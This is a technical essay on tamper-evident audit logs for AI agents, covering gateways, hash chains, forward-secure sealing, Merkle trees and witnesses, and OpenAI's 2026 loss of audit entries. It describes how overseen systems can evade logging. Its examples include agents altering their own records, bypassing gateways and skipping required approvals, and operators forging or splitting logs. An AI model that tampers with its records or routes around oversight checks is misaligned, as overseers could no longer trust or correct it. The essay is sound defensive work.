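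A recorder inside the agent can capture the most, including the prompt, the reasoning, failed attempts and plans that the agent dropped. But it misses any action that a programmer forgot to add logging for, and OpenTelemetry asks developers to add logging by hand for tool calls that the automatic software doesn't cover. A recorder inside the agent is also the easiest for the agent to tamper with, and most of the agents that Qin and colleagues tested could alter their own records. Sharif allows an agent to write its own log only at the two lowest levels of identity checking, and recommends an independent recorder at higher levels.

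A gateway is a checkpoint that every tool call is supposed to pass through. It can log the full request, the reply and any decision to block the call, and it can write an entry before the action happens. Nian and colleagues report that one gateway added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a call, which is negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. It recorded which agent made the call, but not the full chain of agents behind it. A gateway can't record what the agent does internally or any call that bypasses it.

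Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to leave anything out. Such a recorder is free of the agent's incentives, but if the hospital runs the gateway, the hospital's own incentives can still affect what is recorded.

The booking system's own log includes every call that reached the system, by whatever route, and shows whether the booking took effect. It doesn't record the prompt, the reasons for the call, or calls that the gateway blocked. If the agent and the staff share one login, the log may not show whether a person or a program made the booking.

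Comparing two of these logs exposes gaps that neither shows alone. If the gateway logged 40 bookings on Tuesday and the booking system logged 41, either one booking bypassed the gateway or the gateway lost an entry. If the gateway logged 41 and the booking system logged 40, either a call failed on the way or the booking system lost its record. Both logs need the same ID for each call so that overseers can find the missing booking. Matching by time is less reliable because clocks drift apart. Sharif requires an alert once the drift exceeds 100 milliseconds.

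Sharif also recommends keeping a searchable log and a separate append-only one, ideally run by someone else, and comparing them hourly or daily. This is useful, but both logs hold copies of the same entries, so an event the recorder failed to record is missing from both. Only a second, independent recorder can catch it.

Neither the gateway nor the booking system helps when the agent does nothing. If the agent wrongly tells the clerk that no appointments are free, there may be no tool call to record, and in that case the only evidence is inside the agent.

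### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In entry 5, this text could show whether the model noticed the pacemaker and dismissed it, or never mentioned it. These faults have different remedies, and no other field distinguishes them. Audita also uses such text. In its maths experiments, one duty required an agent's answer to match the one it had reached in its working, and checking this required access to the working.

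The main objection to logging a model's written reasoning is that it may not be what produced the answer. A model can give an acceptable-sounding reason for a choice it made on other grounds, and a reviewer who believes it may clear an agent that needed a closer look. The text also repeats medical details, takes up space, and may be unavailable if the model's provider hides it.

Sharif's compromise is an optional hash of the reasoning, which helps only if someone kept the text. Keeping the full text seems more justified for actions that could seriously hurt someone, provided it is kept in a separate store with tighter access than the main log. Investigators should treat the text as a lead to check against the other entries. Routine bookings probably need only the hash, or no record of the reasoning at all.

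### How OpenAI lost three months of entries

None of these fields helps if the entry never reaches the log. OpenAI (2026) described such a failure in the audit logs of its API Platform, which businesses use to build its models into their own software. The logs record administrative events, such as who created an access key, but not conversations with the models.

In November 2025 OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones. Engineers incorrectly set a configuration value that one of the new services needed to publish its audit entries. Customers could still create keys and add users through that service, but the entries for those actions went missing. A second, unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring of the same system, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries, so it learned of the problem from customer complaints.

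OpenAI opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026, about three months after the problem began. Its engineers found error messages about the failed writes, traced them to the missing setting and deployed a fix at 19:04, a little over two hours later.

The failure affected 18 types of event, including the creation, change and deletion of access keys, service accounts, projects and users. On 20 February OpenAI asked Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for a detailed history of changes to the database, but none was available. OpenAI's internal copies were also incomplete. Two days later, the company began to rebuild what it could from other data.

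The rebuilt entries have no "actor" field, which held the user, key or service account behind each action, along with details such as the internet address and browser. No other system had stored this information, so OpenAI lost it permanently. For six types of update, OpenAI could restore only the latest change to each item. If someone had raised a project's limits in December and put them back in January, the December change would be missing.

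If a thief created an access key over Christmas, the restored log may show that the key exists and when it appeared, but not whose account the thief used, which an investigator would ask first. OpenAI advised customers to check their own identity and change-management logs for the period.

There was no attacker here and no tampering. A hash chain would have detected nothing, since the lost entries never entered the log.

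### How to notice the next gap

If every entry has a sequence number, a jump from 6 to 8 shows that entry 7 is missing. The service where the event happens has to assign the number before it tries to publish the entry. If the central log numbers entries as they arrive, an entry that never arrives leaves no gap, and OpenAI's log would have looked complete. Sharif's draft has no sequence number, but it recommends recording a count of entries at the end of each session and requires a special entry when an agent resumes after a crash that left a gap.

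A sequence number reveals a loss only when a later entry arrives, so it can't show that a service has stopped sending entries altogether. To detect that, each service needs its own *heartbeat*, an entry sent at fixed intervals, perhaps every minute, with the number of the last event the service recorded. It must be sent by the same route as the service's real entries. A single heartbeat for OpenAI's whole logging system could have continued throughout the failure, because the other services were working.

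*Alerts on falling volume.* A service can also send heartbeats normally while one type of event goes unrecorded, so OpenAI now monitors for unexpected drops in the number of entries of each type. This works badly for rare events. If events arrive independently at an average of λ a day, the chance of seeing none in t days is e^(−λt). To keep false alarms below one in a thousand, λt has to be about 7. If an event happens once a day on average, the alert can go off after a week without entries. If it happens twice a month, the alert has to wait more than three months, roughly as long as OpenAI's gap lasted. For rare events it is better to run a test, such as creating a dummy key each morning and checking that an entry appears.

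*Markers for steps that may not happen.* Nian and colleagues point out that measuring how much of a run the log covers doesn't show whether a missing step never happened or wasn't recorded. They suggest marking when each phase starts and ends. In the hospital, the log would record that the agent asked for approval and that the approval step closed, with or without an answer. If the log has the closing marker but not entry 6, the safety team knows that either the entry was lost or the approval was skipped, and can ask the clinician which.

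OpenAI is adding actor details to its database records, so that it has a second source from which to rebuild the log next time. These details have to be recorded in advance. Nian and colleagues describe a way to recover authorship afterwards, from statistical patterns hidden in the text that each agent writes, but in a test with all the agents' identifiers removed, it attributed only 21% to 24% correctly. Other methods managed 0% to 4%, but the new one is still too unreliable to settle a dispute. It also can't show whether an action broke a rule.

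The operator has to decide beforehand whether the agent keeps working when logging fails. For high-risk systems, Sharif's draft requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message or updating a database. Taken literally, this means the agent can't take any such action if it can't write the entry first.

If the agent stops whenever the log is unavailable, an attacker can shut down the hospital's bookings by attacking the log, and a patient who urgently needs a scan shouldn't have to wait for the log to recover. But if the agent carries on, the attacker can act unseen, which is more useful to them. For routine bookings the agent should stop, since the clerk can book by hand. For urgent ones, a person could take over the decision while the software saves entries locally. The log should afterwards show when the gap began and ended.

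Most of the events OpenAI lost recorded actions that could have waited. Few customers need a new access key within a minute. If the service had refused to create keys without an audit entry, customers would have complained on the first day, and the gap might have lasted only hours. Refusing to act without an entry works only if the service waits for the log to confirm each one. In November 2025, writes to the log were failing, and the service continued as if they had succeeded.

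## Making changes to the log detectable

Once an entry is in the log, the operator needs a way to show that nobody has changed it. The usual starting point is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Sharif's draft format requires such a chain.

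### How a hash chain works

The software computes the hash of entry i as

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Entry 1 has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value for h₀, often a row of zeros. It hashes h₀ with entry 1 to get h₁, then h₁ with entry 2 to get h₂, and so on. In the hospital's log, h₈ therefore depends on every character of all eight entries.

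Suppose the clinician never answered the request for approval, the agent booked the scan anyway, and entry 6 reads "no answer". After the radiographer notices the pacemaker, an administrator changes entry 6 to "approved, clinician D-052". The safety team then recomputes the chain from the beginning. The four-character hashes below are illustrative; a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.

| Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed hash | Match? |
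|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7c1e | 7c1e | Yes |
| 6 | b940 | 2fd8 | No |
| 7 | 05a3 | e61b | No |
| 8 | d27f | 934c | No |

Entries 7 and 8 fail although nobody changed them, because the new hash of entry 6 affects both of their hashes. The team can check whether the administrator changed them too by restarting the calculation from the stored hash of entry 6. If entries 7 and 8 now match, only entry 6 has changed.

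The administrator could also replace the stored hash of entry 6, but that moves the first mismatch to entry 7. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, the checker reports the first break and its type: a missing sequence number, a wrong link to the previous entry, or an entry that doesn't match its own hash.

### What a bare chain misses

If the administrator deletes entries 6, 7 and 8, the remaining five still form a valid chain, and the log looks as though the agent proposed a scan and then stopped.

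The administrator could instead keep all eight entries, edit entry 6, and recompute every hash from there to the end, which takes less than a millisecond. The hash chain would then be valid even though the log is false.

A copy of the latest hash, stored where the administrator can't change it, exposes both attacks. The shortened log doesn't contain that hash, and the rewritten log ends in a different one. *aiAuthZ* lets operators export the latest hash for this purpose, and acknowledges that without an outside copy, nobody could detect a privileged user rewriting the whole log. The copy takes 32 bytes, but it can reveal changes only to entries that existed when it was made. An outside witness is the best holder, because the hospital could replace its own copy.

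Keeping a copy of the hash doesn't help if the software never logged the event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on the log that an agent's harness (the software that runs the agent) keeps about itself. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's log flagged none, while a log kept outside the harness flagged them all.

The paper also gives a short proof that better cryptography wouldn't have helped. Suppose the agent at one hospital obtained approval for every booking, while the agent at another skipped approval once and logged nothing about that booking. Both hospitals can submit the same entries with the same hashes and signatures, so no test of the submitted log can distinguish them. A signed log can still prove a violation if it contains an authentic booking that is missing from a complete list of approvals. Proving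 there were no violations requires an independent record that would have shown one, such as the booking system's own log.

### Keys that the logger destroys

Forward-secure logging makes it much harder to change old entries without detection. The logger gives each entry an authentication code computed with a secret key, then replaces the key and destroys the old one. An attacker who steals the current key can't use it to forge earlier entries.

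The idea dates from the late 1990s. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee first defined the property and proposed authentication codes with changing keys. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined changing keys with a hash chain. Slightly simplified, their method works like this:

1. Before the log opens, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a random first key, k₁. The trusted machine keeps a copy.
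2. For each entry, the logger uses the current key kᵢ to compute an authentication code over hᵢ. Because hᵢ depends on all the earlier entries, the code covers them too.
3. The logger computes the next key, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ).
4. It overwrites kᵢ, leaving no copy on the machine.

A hash is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so anyone with k₆ can find k₇ but not k₅. The trusted machine still has k₁, so it can compute every key and check every code.

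Now suppose an intruder takes over the hospital's logging machine just after it has written entry 5 and replaced k₅ with k₆.

| What the intruder tries | Entries 1 to 5 | Entry 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forge or alter an entry | The next check exposes it | Works, because the intruder has k₆ |
| Delete an entry | Works, but the next check should expose it | The intruder can simply not write it |
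| Read an entry | Impossible if the logger encrypted it | Works |

The last row depends on an extra step, in which Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry with a key derived from that entry's authentication key, and the logger destroys both keys. The journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999), describes the whole method as taking little computation, since it needs little beyond hashing and symmetric encryption.

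Timing is important. If the intruder arrives a moment earlier, before the logger overwrites k₅, entry 5 is open to forgery as well.

Detecting deletions at the end of the log takes extra measures. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, a finished log has a closing entry. An intruder who cuts the log back to entry 3 can't write a valid closing entry there, because that would require k₄. But a log still in use has no closing entry. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that if a system stores its codes in plain form, an intruder can delete recent entries and present an older code as the latest. Their system, Nitro, encrypts the codes it stores, so the intruder can't recover the older one.

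Zhao and colleagues also define security more strictly than earlier work. In their definition, an attacker chooses what the system logs, then receives the current key and all the stored codes. The attacker wins by producing an altered log that passes the auditor's check. Adding entries at the end doesn't count as altering the log, because an intruder who controls the machine can always do that.

Forward security assumes that the machine could be trusted at the start and that it destroyed its keys. The hospital's administrator could copy k₁ on the first morning and rewrite the log at any later date. So could the safety team, if the hospital gives it k₁ to keep. Forward security therefore protects well against an outside thief, or an agent that takes over its machine halfway through a task, but poorly against the operator.

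Forward-secure sealing is also difficult to implement properly. Almost all modern Linux distributions install journald, a logging system that offers it. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found several vulnerabilities, which they blame on a gap between the cryptographic model and the way journald used it in a larger system. Launchpad's *CVE 2023-31438* describes a flaw that let an attacker cut off part of a sealed log and resume sealing without causing an error. The vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability, which is hard to accept because sealing is meant to reveal such changes.

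*waxseal*, an open-source logging library for AI agents, tries to avoid this flaw by comparing the log with the state of the key. If the key has advanced eight times but the log has only five entries, three are missing. The intruder can't return the key to an earlier state to match the shortened log.

Some systems seal the log only at intervals to save work, so an intruder who breaks in between two seals can rewrite every entry made since the last one. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes one such deployment, which also gives each component its own key.

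### Secret-key codes or signatures

| | Ordinary secret-key code | Forward-secure code | Ordinary digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can verify it? | Anyone with the secret key | Anyone with the first key | Anyone, using the public key |
| Who can forge it? | Anyone with the secret key, including the verifier | A holder of the first key can forge any entry; an intruder can forge only new ones | Anyone with the private key, including the operator |
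| How much space does it take? | 8 bytes in recent high-speed loggers | The same | 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve method; at least 2,420 for the post-quantum method ML-DSA |

A secret-key code is enough if the hospital's safety team only wants to detect a thief's changes to the log. The team needs a signature in a dispute with a regulator, but an ordinary signing key stays the same from day to day, so an intruder who steals it from the logging machine can sign a new version of last month's log.

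Combining signatures with changing keys also protects older entries. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) added signatures to forward-secure logging, so that someone able to check a log is no longer automatically able to write one. In one method, the logger uses each private key to sign the next public key, then destroys that private key. A verifier can then follow the public keys from the first to the last.

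Signatures take more computing than secret-key codes, and post-quantum signatures could take up more space than the entries themselves. But the logger doesn't have to sign every entry. A signature on h₈ covers all eight entries, so the hospital could sign once per session or once per hundred entries. *NovaFabric* signs the record of a whole session and adds a timestamp from a trusted service. Until the logger signs, however, only the chain protects recent entries.

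For entry 6, who signs matters more than the method. If the logger signs "approved, clinician D-052", the signature shows only that the logger wrote this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) recommends that the approval itself carry a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. If the clinician had to sign the scan request, the administrator could no longer invent an approval just by editing the log. They would also need the clinician's key, so the hospital's IT department shouldn't be able to use that key or quietly issue a replacement.

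### Storage that refuses edits

Hashes and keys can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Schneier and Kelsey explain that prevention takes hardware that cannot overwrite what it has stored, such as write-once disks or paper printouts. An intruder on the network can't remove printed pages, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

Cloud storage can do something similar with locked retention, where the service refuses to change or delete a stored file until a period set by the operator ends. Amazon's S3 storage has a "governance" mode that specially authorised staff can override, and a "compliance" mode that nobody can override except by closing the whole account. Only compliance mode gives much protection against an operator who wants to delete a log, and even then someone other than the operator should watch the account.

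The log should also have its own account, with different administrators from those who run the agent. The logger's credentials should only let it add entries. Mishra and Sekar use a remote server set up like this in *Sealing the Window*. The monitored machine can send new records to the server but can't remove old ones, so an intruder who gains full control of the machine can't change or delete the records already sent.

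For an AI agent, this separation matters more than the choice of cryptography, because many of the agents that Qin and colleagues tested could alter their own records. If the agent could write to the log directly, it could add a false approval, and the chain would protect that entry like any genuine one. *aiAuthZ* puts the log and the authorisation checks on a different machine from the agent. The software that runs the agent has no keys and can't change the rules.

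Operators should check that storage known as append-only actually is. *waxseal* warns against the common mistake of keeping evidence in the "compacted" mode of Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs. This mode deletes older records to save space.

### The exposure window

A record usually becomes safe from alteration only some time after the event it describes. During this exposure window, the record sits in the machine's ordinary memory, where an intruder with full control can erase it.

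Mishra and Sekar measured how long an intruder needs to shut down the logger. From 15 recent Linux vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user take full control, they chose the three with the fastest working attacks. These took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds from launch. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *The HitchHiker’s Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches*, reproduced one of the same attacks and deleted the logs within about 12 milliseconds.

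Several systems aim for a shorter window, by different means:

| System | How it protects records | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| auditd, the standard Linux logger | Writes to an ordinary file | 1 to 10 seconds on a busy machine |
| eAudit, a faster logger | Writes to an ordinary file | About 75 milliseconds when busy, 7 seconds when idle |
| HardLog | Sends records to a dedicated device | 15 milliseconds for most events |
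| WinSeal | Sends records quickly to a remote server | Under 1 millisecond when busy, 3.6 when idle |
| HitchHiker | Locks the memory that holds the records | 0.1 to 1 millisecond, depending on the setting |

The figures for eAudit and WinSeal are medians. The teams used different machines and tests, so small differences between the rows mean little.

eAudit's long window on an idle machine came as a surprise to Mishra and Sekar, who found it when a test program failed to start. Each processor core collected records in its own buffer and checked only that buffer. A core with nothing to do could leave records there for many seconds. In WinSeal, which Mishra and Sekar presented in May 2026, active cores empty the buffers of idle ones. It slowed their test programs by an average of 9.5%, or 15% with authentication codes as well.

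HardLog and HitchHiker rely on special hardware. HardLog's separate audit device protects the most critical events immediately. HitchHiker collects records in ordinary memory, then uses the processor's protections to block the operating system from accessing that memory, which is quicker than copying the records elsewhere. HitchHiker slowed programs by about 6% on average. In the most powerful attack that Zhang and colleagues tested, it saved at least 97% of the records at the slowest setting. The missing records all concerned the last step, after the intruder had gained control, so investigators could still see how the attack succeeded.

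A system can remove the window by delaying each event until its record is safe, but this can slow down a busy server. Zhang and colleagues found that OmniLog, which works this way, slowed one database program by 52.6%.

Nitro computes an authentication code for each event as it happens, inside the core of the operating system, and immediately overwrites the key. An intruder can still delete the record but can't hide the deletion. This is less useful than saving the record because, as Mishra and Sekar point out, investigators who know only that entries are missing must assume the worst about everything on the machine. A logger can also lose records without any attacker. Zhao and colleagues found that, under heavy load, the systems they compared with Nitro dropped between 31% and 98% of their data, while Nitro dropped almost none.

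Measured slowdowns depend heavily on the test. The papers on two earlier systems, KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, reported slowdowns of around 10%. Mishra and Sekar measured slowdowns of up to about 3,000% for the same systems on eight processor cores. They also reproduced the lower figures with the lighter tests from the original papers. One QuickLog2 test produced only 4,000 events a second, while Mishra and Sekar's produced many times more.

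The hospital's agent produces far fewer entries per second than even the lighter test. It makes a tool call every few seconds, so its gateway can send each entry to the remote log and wait for confirmation before letting the agent act. The exposure window for those entries is then effectively zero. Schneier and Kelsey made the same point about their own scheme, noting that a logger with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine can simply send every entry there. Forward-secure keys are still useful when the connection fails and entries pile up locally. The millisecond systems are more relevant to the machine the agent runs on, whose operating system may record hundreds of thousands of events a second. That machine's log may be the only evidence of how an agent got past the gateway.

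### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder for AI agents that combines many of these methods, and measured what each one adds. The recorder intercepts each tool call and logs the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the data the agent used, the versions of the code, and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid logging it.

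The recorder stores each event's full content separately from a small record that holds its hash, and it links these records in a hash chain. After each batch of 100 events, it also builds a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top value changes if anything beneath it changes. Each batch's final hash covers that value and the previous batch's final hash, so a missing batch can be detected. In the full version, the recorder also publishes this final hash on a blockchain.

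The team tested five versions, each with one more layer than the one before, mostly on simulated agents making up to 10,000 tool calls. They then edited or deleted entries at ten positions in the log.

| Version | Median time per event | Time for the slowest 1% of events | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON text | 20.3 microseconds | At least 0.03 milliseconds | 272 | None |
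| Fixed fields and binary encoding | 6.0 | 0.01 | 476 | None |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 | 0.08 | 477 | 9 of 10 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 4.1 | 512 | 10 of 10 |
| With blockchain publication | 47.6 | 30.0 | 512 | 10 of 10 |

Compared with plain text, the full version added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The abstract gives the added delay as about 48 microseconds, but that is the total time. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the full version added about 14 microseconds per event. All of these times are trivial for an agent that waits seconds for a model. The occasional 30-millisecond delay comes from preparing and signing a blockchain transaction after each batch, which a live system could do in the background.

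The hash chain missed only a change to the last entry, because no later entry could reveal it. The Merkle tree caught that change, but only because the test log's 10,000 events divided exactly into batches of 100, so the last entry was already in a finished batch. In a live log, up to 99 recent entries would be waiting for their batch to close, protected only by the hash chain. At one event a second, an entry could wait more than a minute and a half. Smaller batches would shorten the wait but require more frequent publication.

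The team also planted failures and tried to find them in the logs. A text search for policy checks in the plain version returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant entry. This is a good argument for clearly named fields, but it has nothing to do with tamper detection. A mature commercial logging system would also have been a tougher comparison than plain text.

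Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Like any gateway, the recorder misses actions that bypass it, and if someone suppresses a single event before it enters a batch, the omission can't be detected from the log. Entries written after an intruder takes over the machine may be false. If the operator loses the stored content, the hashes show that a log existed but not what was in it. An operator can also delay publishing its hashes, and nobody will notice unless someone is watching. To partly address bypassing, the team suggests running the gateway on trusted hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, but they have not built this.

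They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. That seems right for a hospital safety team looking for honest mistakes, provided the hospital's managers can't override the write-once restriction.

### False alarms

A check can fail even when nobody has tampered with the log. A hash depends on exact bytes, and software can write the same information in several ways. JSON, a common text format for logs, allows fields in any order. One program may write a time as 10:42:07.500 and another as 10:42:07.5. The "é" in a patient's name can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. If the hospital moves its log to a database that changes any of these details, the recomputed hashes will no longer match, even though the information is the same.

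The usual remedy is a canonical encoding, which allows only one way to write each piece of data. *aiAuthZ* uses a canonical form of JSON. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose CBOR, a binary format, because they found JSON's treatment of decimals, field order and accented characters too unreliable. The operator can also store the exact bytes that went into the hash and never reformat them.

Careless formatting can give two different entries the same hash. If the software joins fields without marking where each one ends, "room 12, bed 3" and "room 1, bed 23" both become "123". Including the length of each field prevents this.

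Changes to the list of fields can cause larger failures. *waxseal* describes an unnamed live system whose developers added fields to the hash without recording which version of the format each entry used. Every old entry then failed verification. In August 2026, a release of beads, a memory tool for agents, accidentally changed the tool's database format. When users went back to the previous version, it would not open the database unless they turned off the safety checks altogether.

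waxseal's answer is to store a fingerprint of the format in every entry, so that the checker applies the rules in force when the logger wrote it. If the checker doesn't recognise the format, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" and not as tampered with. This is a sensible distinction, but investigators shouldn't treat "unverifiable" as harmless. Going by the order of checks in waxseal's documentation, an administrator who edited entry 6 and gave it a made-up format fingerprint might get this result instead of an alarm. The team should find the software that wrote the entry, or establish that no such version ever existed.

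Two programs writing at once can also break a chain. If both read h₅ and each adds an entry 6, the log splits in two, and a checker may report an attack. To prevent this, waxseal and Agent Flight Recorder make writers take turns.

In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, the key changes with each entry, so if one entry is lost, the checker's keys no longer match the logger's and every later entry fails verification. Mishra and Sekar avoid this by choosing each key by the entry's sequence number. If entry 6 is lost, the checker can report that it is missing and still verify entries 7 and 8.

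False alarms are dangerous because staff learn to ignore them. If a software update makes 10,000 old entries fail on the same morning, probably nobody will notice that one of them failed for a different reason. Before such an update, the hospital should verify the whole log with the old software and store the result and the latest hash outside the system. Anyone who later finds that an old entry fails can check whether it also failed before the update.

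## Letting outsiders verify the log without trusting its owner

A hash chain is little use to outsiders while the operator holds the only copy, because the operator can delete a bad day's entries and recompute the rest. According to the own documentation of halo-record, the open-source logging tool, a chain held by the operator proves integrity (nobody has edited or reordered the entries) but not completeness (none are missing). This overstates what the chain proves, because the operator can also recompute it after an edit.

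halo-record's remedy is a witness, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. Operators can also run a witness of their own, but the documentation warns that this won't convince a customer. In August 2026 the users were mostly engineers and security researchers trying the software out, Kuan told Help Net Security, though insurers were starting to ask about such records.

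With a hash chain, to show a regulator that entry 6 belongs to the witnessed log, the hospital has to hand over every later entry up to the witnessed hash, including those about other patients. A Merkle tree lets it hand over a few dozen hashes instead of those later entries.

### A Merkle tree over eight entries

A Merkle tree hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. For the hospital's session it looks like this, with each label showing which entries the hash covers:

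```
                     root (1-8)
                  /              \
              1-4                  5-8
            /     \              /     \
         1-2       3-4        5-6       7-8
        /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
       1     2   3     4    5     6   7     8
```

The exact rules below come from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates:

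hash of an entry = H(0 ‖ entry)

hash of a pair = H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the number in the left branch is the largest power of two below the total. A log with six entries therefore has entries 1 to 4 on the left and 5 and 6 on the right.

The operator then signs a tree head, a short statement of the log's size and root at a given time. The hospital can send this to outsiders without sending any entries.

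**Inclusion proof.** Suppose a regulator has the tree head for all eight entries, and the hospital shows it entry 6, the approval. To prove that this entry is in the log, the hospital adds three hashes: those of entry 5, entries 7–8 and entries 1–4. The regulator then:

1. hashes entry 6
2. combines the result with the hash of entry 5 to get the hash for 5–6
3. combines that with the hash for 7–8 to get the hash for 5–8
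4. combines the hash for 1–4 with that to get the root, and compares it with the root in the tree head.

If the hospital had changed "no answer" to "approved", it would need to find three other hashes that produced the same root, which is practically impossible. The regulator doesn't see the other seven entries, but it does get the hash of entry 5. If that entry is short and predictable, the regulator could guess its text and check whether the guess has the same hash. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

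**Consistency proof.** An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in one version of the log. The regulator also needs to know that each new version only added to the old one. Suppose it stored a tree head just after entry 6 and later receives one for eight entries. The hospital again supplies three hashes, for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8, and the regulator checks two equations:

old root = H(1 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₆)

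new root = H(1 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ H(1 ‖ h₅₋₆ ‖ h₇₋₈))

The same value of h₅₋₆ has to work in both. If an administrator rewrote entry 6 between the two tree heads, no value will work in both, so the hospital can't produce a valid proof.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

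### The history tree

Merkle trees were already an established way to authenticate fixed data. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted them to a growing log with an untrusted owner. Their "history tree" can reconstruct the root of any earlier version, which makes short consistency proofs possible. Laurie and colleagues describe their own tree as essentially the same, except in how it works when it isn't full.

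Crosby and Wallach collected four million system-log entries from 13 of their department's servers and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million. They used one processor core.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proof for an entry chosen at random | 3,100 bytes on average |
| The same proof with a hash chain | About 800 megabytes |
| Entries added per second, signing after each one | 1,750 |
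| Entries added per second, with signing done elsewhere | 10,500 |
| Inclusion proofs per second, for recent entries held in memory | 8,600 |
| Inclusion proofs per second, for entries anywhere in the log | 32 |

The hash-chain figure is so large because a proof contains 40 million hashes on average, at 20 bytes each. The tree's proofs are longer than a list of hashes alone, partly because each node also carried labels for searching.

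Signing took 83% of the time needed to add an entry. Crosby and Wallach estimated that signing once every 16 entries would raise the speed to about 17,000 entries a second. The last figure in the table, 32 proofs a second, is low because of the time a 2009 hard disk took to find old data. At that rate, a regulator could still check a random sample of 1,000 entries in about half a minute.

The labels let an overseer check that search results are complete. Suppose the hospital flags every booking made without an answer from a clinician. A pair's hash carries the flag if either entry beneath it does, and the tree's hashes cover the flags too. When the regulator asks for all flagged bookings, the hospital returns them with a proof that every branch it left out is unflagged. This helps an overseer with limited time, but the search will miss any booking that the hospital's software failed to flag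 when it wrote the entry.

Crosby and Wallach stress that a tree is tamper-evident only if someone audits it. An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular tree head can freely change the entries that only that head covers. They therefore want whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting tree head to an auditor immediately, and suggest that accounting firms could audit their corporate customers' logs this way.

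### Split views

The hospital could also keep two logs and show them to different people, which is called a split view. Entry 6 might read "approved, clinician D-052" in the log shown to the regulator and "no answer" in the log shown to the clinician's lawyer. Each log has its own signed tree heads and is internally consistent, so each passes every inclusion and consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split view can defeat their checks, and leave the remedy outside their specification.

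The simplest remedy is for the regulator and the lawyer to compare tree heads. If the hospital's signature is on both heads and they have the same size but different roots, that is strong evidence of a split view or a stolen key. If the sizes differ, the regulator and the lawyer can ask the hospital for a consistency proof, which it won't be able to give if the view is split. But they may not know about each other.

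A witness compares a log's tree heads on behalf of outsiders. It stores the last tree head it accepted from each log and countersigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one trustworthy witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but several are needed to show reliably that everyone sees the same log. Witnesses don't read the entries, so the same witness can serve a hospital, a bank and a software company.

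If people require too few countersignatures, a log's operator can show them different versions. Suppose a log has ten witnesses and the lawyer accepts any tree head with three countersignatures. Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors certificate logs, pointed out in an online discussion that the operator could then get three witnesses to sign one version and the other seven to sign another. Whoever monitors the log must therefore require at least eight, so that at least one witness would have to sign both versions.

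In general, if there are n witnesses, one reader requires a countersignatures and another requires b, they are protected when

a + b > n + f

where f is the number of witnesses that might cheat by signing both versions. With ten honest witnesses and the same rule for everyone, six countersignatures are enough. If two might cheat, readers need seven. Ayer also warned that an operator can hide new entries by serving an old tree head, so readers should check its date as well.

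Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, applies these ideas to private logs, including logs of AI agents' actions. Like Sharif's log format, it is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF. The entries stay with the operator, and only a signed "checkpoint", similar to a tree head, goes to the witnesses. An operator that chooses to publish checkpoints has to follow several rules:

- It must declare the longest interval it will leave between checkpoints, so that a missing one is noticeable.
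- Each checkpoint must include the size and hash of the previous one. A witness must compare these with the last checkpoint it accepted, and treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering and not as an error to retry.
- It must name its witnesses. One that it runs itself doesn't count.
- It may not claim outside protection for entries made since the last witnessed checkpoint.

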